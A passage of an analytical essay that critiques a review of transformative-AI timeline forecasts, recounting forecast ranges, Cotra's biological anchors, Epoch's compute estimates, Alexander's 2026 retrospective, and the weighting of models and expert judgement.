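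The result is an upper bound because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A Go program, for example, can beat every human while playing in a recognisably inhuman style. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post presenting the approach, likewise treats the result as a limit on how hard TAI can be to train, not as a prediction that developers will train it to copy people exactly.

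Epoch then projected algorithmic progress, prices and spending much as Cotra had, and got a 10% chance of TAI by 2025 and 50% by 2033. Since the compute figure is an upper bound, the 50% date should mean "2033 or earlier", but Qureshi lists it as an ordinary median. The bound also depends on Epoch's view that writing papers is one of the hardest parts of automating science. Scientists also run experiments, and if those prove harder for AI, TAI could need more compute than the bound allows. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* warns that its outputs are not the authors' all-things-considered views.

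Qureshi also asks whether the scaling law can support the forecast, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to general internet text, not scientific papers. Epoch replies that similar laws hold for many kinds of data and that scientific writing is unlikely to be much harder to learn, though it would welcome better evidence. The trend might also not last, but Epoch replies that this kind of scaling has already held over about 24 orders of magnitude of compute. That record is a good reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but it gives much less assurance that the trend will hold all the way to human-level writing. Epoch concedes that for much larger models "the error in our estimate will tend to be quite high".

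Developers might also run out of good training data. Qureshi replies, on behalf of the scaling hypothesis, that with enough compute, models could generate their own data or learn by playing against themselves, so progress would slow somewhat and the forecast would change little. That is plausible if the slowdown is mild. For example, if excess loss fell with the 0.12 power of compute instead of the 0.15 power, cutting it tenfold would take almost 50 times more compute, which is about three years' growth if effective compute rises 3.6-fold a year. If progress stopped altogether, the forecast would fail however much developers spent.

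### The growth rate that made the forecast late

Qureshi says she is mainly interested in how the two models estimate required compute, and she writes little about available compute. She also reports that Cotra's median barely moves when the assumptions change. In an example she credits to Alexander, four of the six anchors still give medians between 2030 and 2070 when each is given all the weight and the assumed investment and algorithmic progress are sharply reduced.

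Every change in growth rates in that example slows progress, so the example cannot show how much earlier the date might be. It also misdescribes Alexander's test. Alexander cut maximum spending from 1% to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and made the price of compute halve every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. But he made algorithmic progress faster, with required compute halving every 1.5 years, and he also changed the weights. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes partly offset others, so this modest shift doesn't show that each one matters little.

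Four years later, Alexander returned to the forecast and reached a quite different conclusion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, February 2026) uses John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with Epoch's data. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute. Her main error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold as the model assumed.

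The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by ten orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10³⁴ FLOP, at different rates. The upper figure is close to Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rate, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 18 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 11 |
| Epoch's data | 10.7-fold | 9.7 |

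Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes about seven of the 18 years. The true error may be larger, because growth of 3.6-fold a year looks too high for Cotra's model. The trends that Epoch AI lists for her model after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, which would make the wait 25 years instead of 18. Epoch also gives 3.6-fold as the yearly growth of physical compute alone, before any algorithmic progress.

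Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for TAI because many researchers could work directly on a narrow problem like image recognition, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Her slower rate accounts for only about a third of the error, because the paper's own rate, equivalent to a gain of 68% a year, would also have been far too slow. Cotra had told readers that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

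Crox also put Epoch's data into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Another weakness of Cotra's model was that it used single numbers for growth rates instead of ranges that would have shown how uncertain they were. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed this out about two years after Cotra's draft and also expected faster algorithmic progress. Partly because it used single numbers, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considers current in 2026. That was a more serious failure than the late median for anyone preparing for transformative AI to arrive early.

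A LessWrong commenter argues that Alexander is too generous because the method was unsound. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, since the errors partly cancel, but it fails when a guess is unrelated to what it is meant to estimate. In the commenter's view, the computations of nematodes have no bearing on how humans evolved, and including them shows that Cotra's way of generating anchors was unreliable. Averaging several such anchors would not help. The commenter also thinks Yudkowsky's forecast was better, and considers test-time compute, which lets a model compute for longer before it answers, the kind of change he warned about. Alexander agrees that test-time compute produced a break in the trend around 2024, but thinks the break was too small to explain Cotra's error.

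Alexander notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result, so the nematodes did not make the forecast late. The critic's wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because nobody can check an estimate of required compute until TAI exists. Crox's date of 2030 agrees with much current opinion, but that agreement doesn't test the anchors, and Alexander can't tell whether they were well chosen or lucky.

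He does think that one of them, the short-horizon anchor, has failed, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived. But the length of a task that an AI can complete is not the same as the length of experience needed to train it. Cotra allowed for models that learn from short stretches of experience and apply the skills to much longer tasks, so the short-horizon anchor could still be right.

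## How the report weighed the evidence

Qureshi observed from her table that most of the recent median predictions put TAI 10 to 40 years away, and that forecasters had lately been moving their dates earlier. She found the 10-to-40-year range notable because the dates could have been spread over centuries, and because people using quite different methods had ended up within a few decades of each other.

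### Recounting the 10-to-40-year range

Qureshi doesn't say which rows she counted. In her summary she says "a majority" of recent medians fall within her range, but in the main text she says "the large majority" of predictions do. The recount below measures from March 2024, so her range runs from 2034 to 2064. It includes the latest forecast from each source that gave a median answer or a 50% date, and counts Cotra's personal date and her model separately. It uses the HLMI forecast from AI Impacts and the AGI forecast from the American public. It leaves out people who gave no 50% date, such as Bengio and Huang.

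The tournament groups gave no such date either, but a straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives one. Besides the superforecasters and AI experts, Qureshi's table includes general existential risk specialists, who gave AGI a 48% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100.

| Distance from March 2024 | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years | US public (2025), Amodei (2025–26), Metaculus (2031), Direct Approach (2033) |
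| On both sides of 10 years | UK public (2030–39) |
| 10 to 40 years | Müller and Bostrom (2040), Cotra (2040), Grace and colleagues (2047), biological anchors (2052), tournament risk specialists (about 2052), tournament AI experts (about 2055), Zhang and colleagues (2060), Karnofsky (2060) |
| Over 40 years | Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2068), superforecasters (about 2077) |

Eight of the 15 forecasts fall inside the range, a slim majority. Counting every row, including FAOL and forecasts that newer ones had replaced, gives ten of 21. The range fits older forecasts best. Of the ten made in 2022 or later, four fall inside it and four are nearer than ten years. The American public's answer deserves little weight, but Metaculus and the Direct Approach are two of her main sources. Her conclusion is about early arrival, so a summary that starts at ten years omits some of the forecasts most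 relevant to that conclusion.

### Reasons to distrust the agreement

Qureshi lists several reasons for doubt, including the effects of question wording, but thinks none of them seriously undermines her observations. Another is Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always seem to put advanced AI about 30 years away. Yudkowsky used it against Cotra's model, whose median was 32 years away, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He also discussed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used trends in computing power to project strong AI for about 2010. The hardware arrived in 2008 without leading to strong AI. Yudkowsky thinks the date also depended on progress in algorithms and on how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires, neither of which Moravec could extrapolate.

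Over a third, but fewer than half, of the specific medians in Qureshi's table were 20 to 40 years away when the forecasters made them. Most of the forecasts in the table come from the same few years, so they would cluster somewhat even if they were accurate.

A longer record gives the law modest support. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions going back to the 1950s and found that 15 to 25 years was the most common answer. It also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that finding to a spreadsheet error. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) found weak evidence of clustering around 20 years and little evidence that a bias caused it. AI Impacts was more worried about selection, since people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become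 AI researchers, and guessed that this could make median dates about two decades too early.

The best reply to Platt's Law, the idea that forecasters habitually put advanced AI 30 years away, is that the forecasts no longer fit it. If they did, the forecast date would move a year later every year. Instead, between February 2023 and February 2024, Metaculus users moved their date ten years earlier. Together with the year that had passed, this cut the wait from 18 years to seven.

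Qureshi also considers information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so each new forecast adds less evidence than it seems to. She suggests the British public may have followed Metaculus, but admits it is very hard to tell copied forecasts from independent ones. Armstrong and Sotala's data suggest that copying was once rare. In a LessWrong discussion of *How We're Predicting AI*, one participant had the impression that predictors "very rarely quote or reference each other".

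Three of the eight forecasts inside the range in Qureshi's table are closely related. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's personal date comes from her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several existing models. Qureshi also acknowledges in a footnote that the two quantitative models may give similar dates partly because both rely on scaling. She argues that the surveys and personal forecasts probably include people who reject scaling, and that their medians still fall in the same range. This is a fair point about the large surveys, whose respondents had many different views, but it applies much less to the personal forecasts.

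Hanson objects that people are too confident about distant events. According to construal-level theory, they think about the near future in detail but about the far future in simple abstractions, so they overlook the messy obstacles. Hanson concludes that a forecast like "TAI within 40 years" deserves little trust. Qureshi gives no specific reply, but one could answer that the objection applies even more to a date over a century away, like Hanson's own, and much less to a forecast for the next three years.

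Hanson also argues from history. AI has gone through "springs" of high hopes and funding, followed by "winters" of disappointment, and he sees no difference in principle between this boom and earlier ones. Optimists have been wrong before. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that within 20 years machines would do any work a man can do. Critical government reports led to deep funding cuts in the 1970s, and a second winter began in the late 1980s, when rule-based "expert systems" failed in situations their developers had not foreseen.

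Another AI winter could delay TAI by years. The current boom has had much more commercial success than earlier ones, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues show, but a fall in investment would still slow the growth of computing power, on which both of Qureshi's models depend.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, whom Qureshi uses as her main source for the sceptics, blames the cycle on four mistakes about intelligence:

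- People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is getting closer to the moon.
- They assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. Chess and complex mathematics have proved easier for machines than charades or walking down a crowded pavement.
- They name programs and tests after human abilities. A system can pass a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without being able to read in the ordinary sense.
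- They suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, although much research ties thinking to the body and the emotions.

The last point applies directly to biological anchors. Mitchell criticises the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain, which Cotra used as a starting point and then raised tenfold for machines.

By late 2026 the first argument had weakened the most. Mitchell wrote that deep-learning systems often could not learn abstract concepts and apply them to new situations. Sceptics used to cite language models' poor scores on ARC, a benchmark of general reasoning, but Convergence Analysis noted in 2025 that a breakthrough by OpenAI's o-series models had weakened that objection. Systems that grew out of text prediction also became commercially useful for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*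 (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. This also weakens the point about names, because customers pay for software that works, regardless of what a test is called.

The second argument has held up better. Mitchell had already listed mathematics among the things that are relatively easy for machines, so the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't count against her. She thought the hard problems were in perception and movement, which the solution didn't test. But if programming and scientific research are also among the easier tasks for machines, AI could transform society without mastering perception or movement.

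Similarly, Qureshi notes that even if human-level intelligence needs a body, developers could give an AI sensors and limbs. AI without a body already does valuable work, so TAI may not require one. In 2021, Mitchell's arguments were good reasons not to be confident of an early date, but they weren't evidence for any particular late one. Qureshi says she has noted the fallacies without evaluating them.

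### Informal judgement or numerical weights

Qureshi never states exactly how much weight she gives each forecast. For example, she says only that she gives FAOL little weight. In Epoch AI's January 2023 literature review, by contrast, eight staff members each divided numerical weights among five models and, separately, among five forecasts based on judgement.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Median | Average weight |
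|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of research without success | After 2100 | 28% |
| Phase transitions | Past economic revolutions | After 2100 | 16% |
| Insights | The rate of major discoveries | After 3000 | 3% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress in scanning and simulating brains | 2064 | 3% |

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model forecasts TAI without relying on scaling. Davidson treats AI research since about 1956 as a series of failed attempts. After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Because this would have given the first attempt a 50% chance, Davidson uses variants with a lower starting probability. The model gives a 20% chance of TAI by 2100.

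Qureshi lists Davidson's model only as further reading and writes that it is hard to build a quantitative model without assuming a predictable trend in performance. Three of Epoch's five models do not assume one, and all three have medians after 2100. Adding them to the recount above would leave eight of 18 forecasts inside her range, which is no longer a majority.

Epoch's weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. The review doesn't combine the two. A reader of Epoch's post on the EA Forum pointed out the 44-year gap and asked how much weight each type should get.

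Numerical weights let readers see where people disagree and substitute their own numbers. The weight on biological anchors, for example, ranged from 14% to 83%. Applying those two people's weights to the models' probabilities gives roughly a 16% and a 41% chance of TAI by 2050. But the weights look more precise than they are, because they are the impressions of eight colleagues. Epoch warns that the averages depend heavily on the weights and even more on the method of averaging. Epoch also had to leave out forecasts that didn't convert easily into probabilities. Qureshi's approach can include Mitchell and LeCun, who give no dates, but nobody can check how she got from her table to her conclusion or work out what would change it.

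### The argument from caution

Qureshi's final argument has two stated premises:

1. Many experts in different fields think TAI could arrive soon, and scaling is a plausible way for that to happen.
2. If it does arrive soon, policymakers and safety researchers will have to act quickly, and being unprepared would be costly.

She concludes that they should prepare for early arrival even if they doubt it, and give it somewhat more importance than its probability alone would justify.

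The argument also depends on the cost of preparing. If early arrival has probability p, and preparing costs C and would avert a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. At a 10% chance, the loss averted has to be more than ten times the cost. The doubts about medians hardly matter here, because p can be far below 50%. Information cascades are a bigger problem, since they weaken the appeal to many experts.

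The downside of preparing for early TAI depends on who is preparing. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, recommends that governments and academics do more to hedge against early arrival. But it warns that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. They could then neglect work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and the essay puts the chance of TAI within five years at only about one in five. People who name a date in their warnings can also lose credibility if nothing happens by then. Qureshi was addressing both policymakers and the AI safety community, and her argument is stronger for the policymakers.

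A more serious problem is that Qureshi changes what she means by "short". At first she means transformative AI arriving within about 15 years. By the end she means anything towards the near end of a 40-year range, because she thinks sceptics such as Hanson and Mitchell would also reject a date 25 to 35 years away. The broader meaning makes the first premise easier to support but weakens the second, since 25 years is enough time to found a research field.

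Using "short" to mean about ten years throughout would repair the argument. Grace and colleagues' survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and Cotra gave TAI 35% by 2036. The superforecasters' 1% by 2030 would justify much less preparation. The case for some preparation therefore still holds, but it rests on fewer forecasts than Qureshi cites. The meaning of "short" has continued to change since. Forethought cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short" meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and that many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

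### Was the shortening noise?

Qureshi was unsure whether the recent shift towards earlier dates was a real change or a passing mood. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey had given an earlier date than respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had been predicting 2029 for decades. She gave more weight to people who had changed their minds for stated reasons, and had found no notable expert who had moved their forecast substantially later.

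Several forecasters changed their dates in 2025. Amodei, Metaculus users, Daniel Kokotajlo (who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*) and his colleague Eli Lifland moved theirs later, while Todd moved his earlier. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

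They mainly cite the time horizon, a measure by the evaluator METR of how long a task AI can complete, counted in human working time. They had estimated that it was doubling every 5.5 months. After new models and a revised version of the measure came out, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

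People who follow the evidence can be expected to revise their forecasts in both directions, and others can check the reasons for these revisions. Still, dates that move by a year and a half in one quarter are not very firm, especially when one measure of coding ability accounts for so much of the change.

Forecasts do seem to have moved earlier over the longer period. Qureshi's range ran from 2034 to 2064, while Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes the range under discussion in early 2026 as the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander's range is one writer's impression, however, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was still giving later dates that spring.

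### Arguing from mechanisms

Qureshi's next report, *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, relies less on what forecasters believe. Convergence Analysis published the 140-page report in February 2025. In it, she defines "short" as within ten years and argues that TAI by 2035 is plausible. The first mechanism she examines is compute scaling, which could run into shortages of data, money or electricity. The second is recursive improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps build a better one. Whether recursive improvement produces TAI by 2035 depends on how fast the improvements come, how long they continue, when the process starts and how far away TAI is at that point.

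She combines the mechanisms into five scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Straight Path | Scaling is enough by itself |
| Rising Tide | Scaling stalls, but income from AI pays for more computing power and restarts it |
| New Spark | Scaling stalls, and AI research by AI keeps progress at its current pace |
| New Engine | Scaling stalls, and AI research by AI speeds progress up |
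| Dual Engine | Scaling continues while AI research by AI speeds progress up |

Two more scenarios rely on a new approach to building AI. Qureshi argues that so many scenarios should raise confidence that transformative AI will arrive early. A commenter on the EA Forum asked whether seven scenarios that are each "plausible" make early arrival "likely".

The five scenarios in the table are separate branches of one tree, so their probabilities can be added, but the total depends on the probability of each. Five branches at 5% each would give a 25% chance, while five at 1% would give only 5%. Splitting one route into several branches doesn't raise the total. Qureshi agreed that forecasts would improve the report. She said she had tried to build a model for it but left it out because small changes to any input altered the results wildly.
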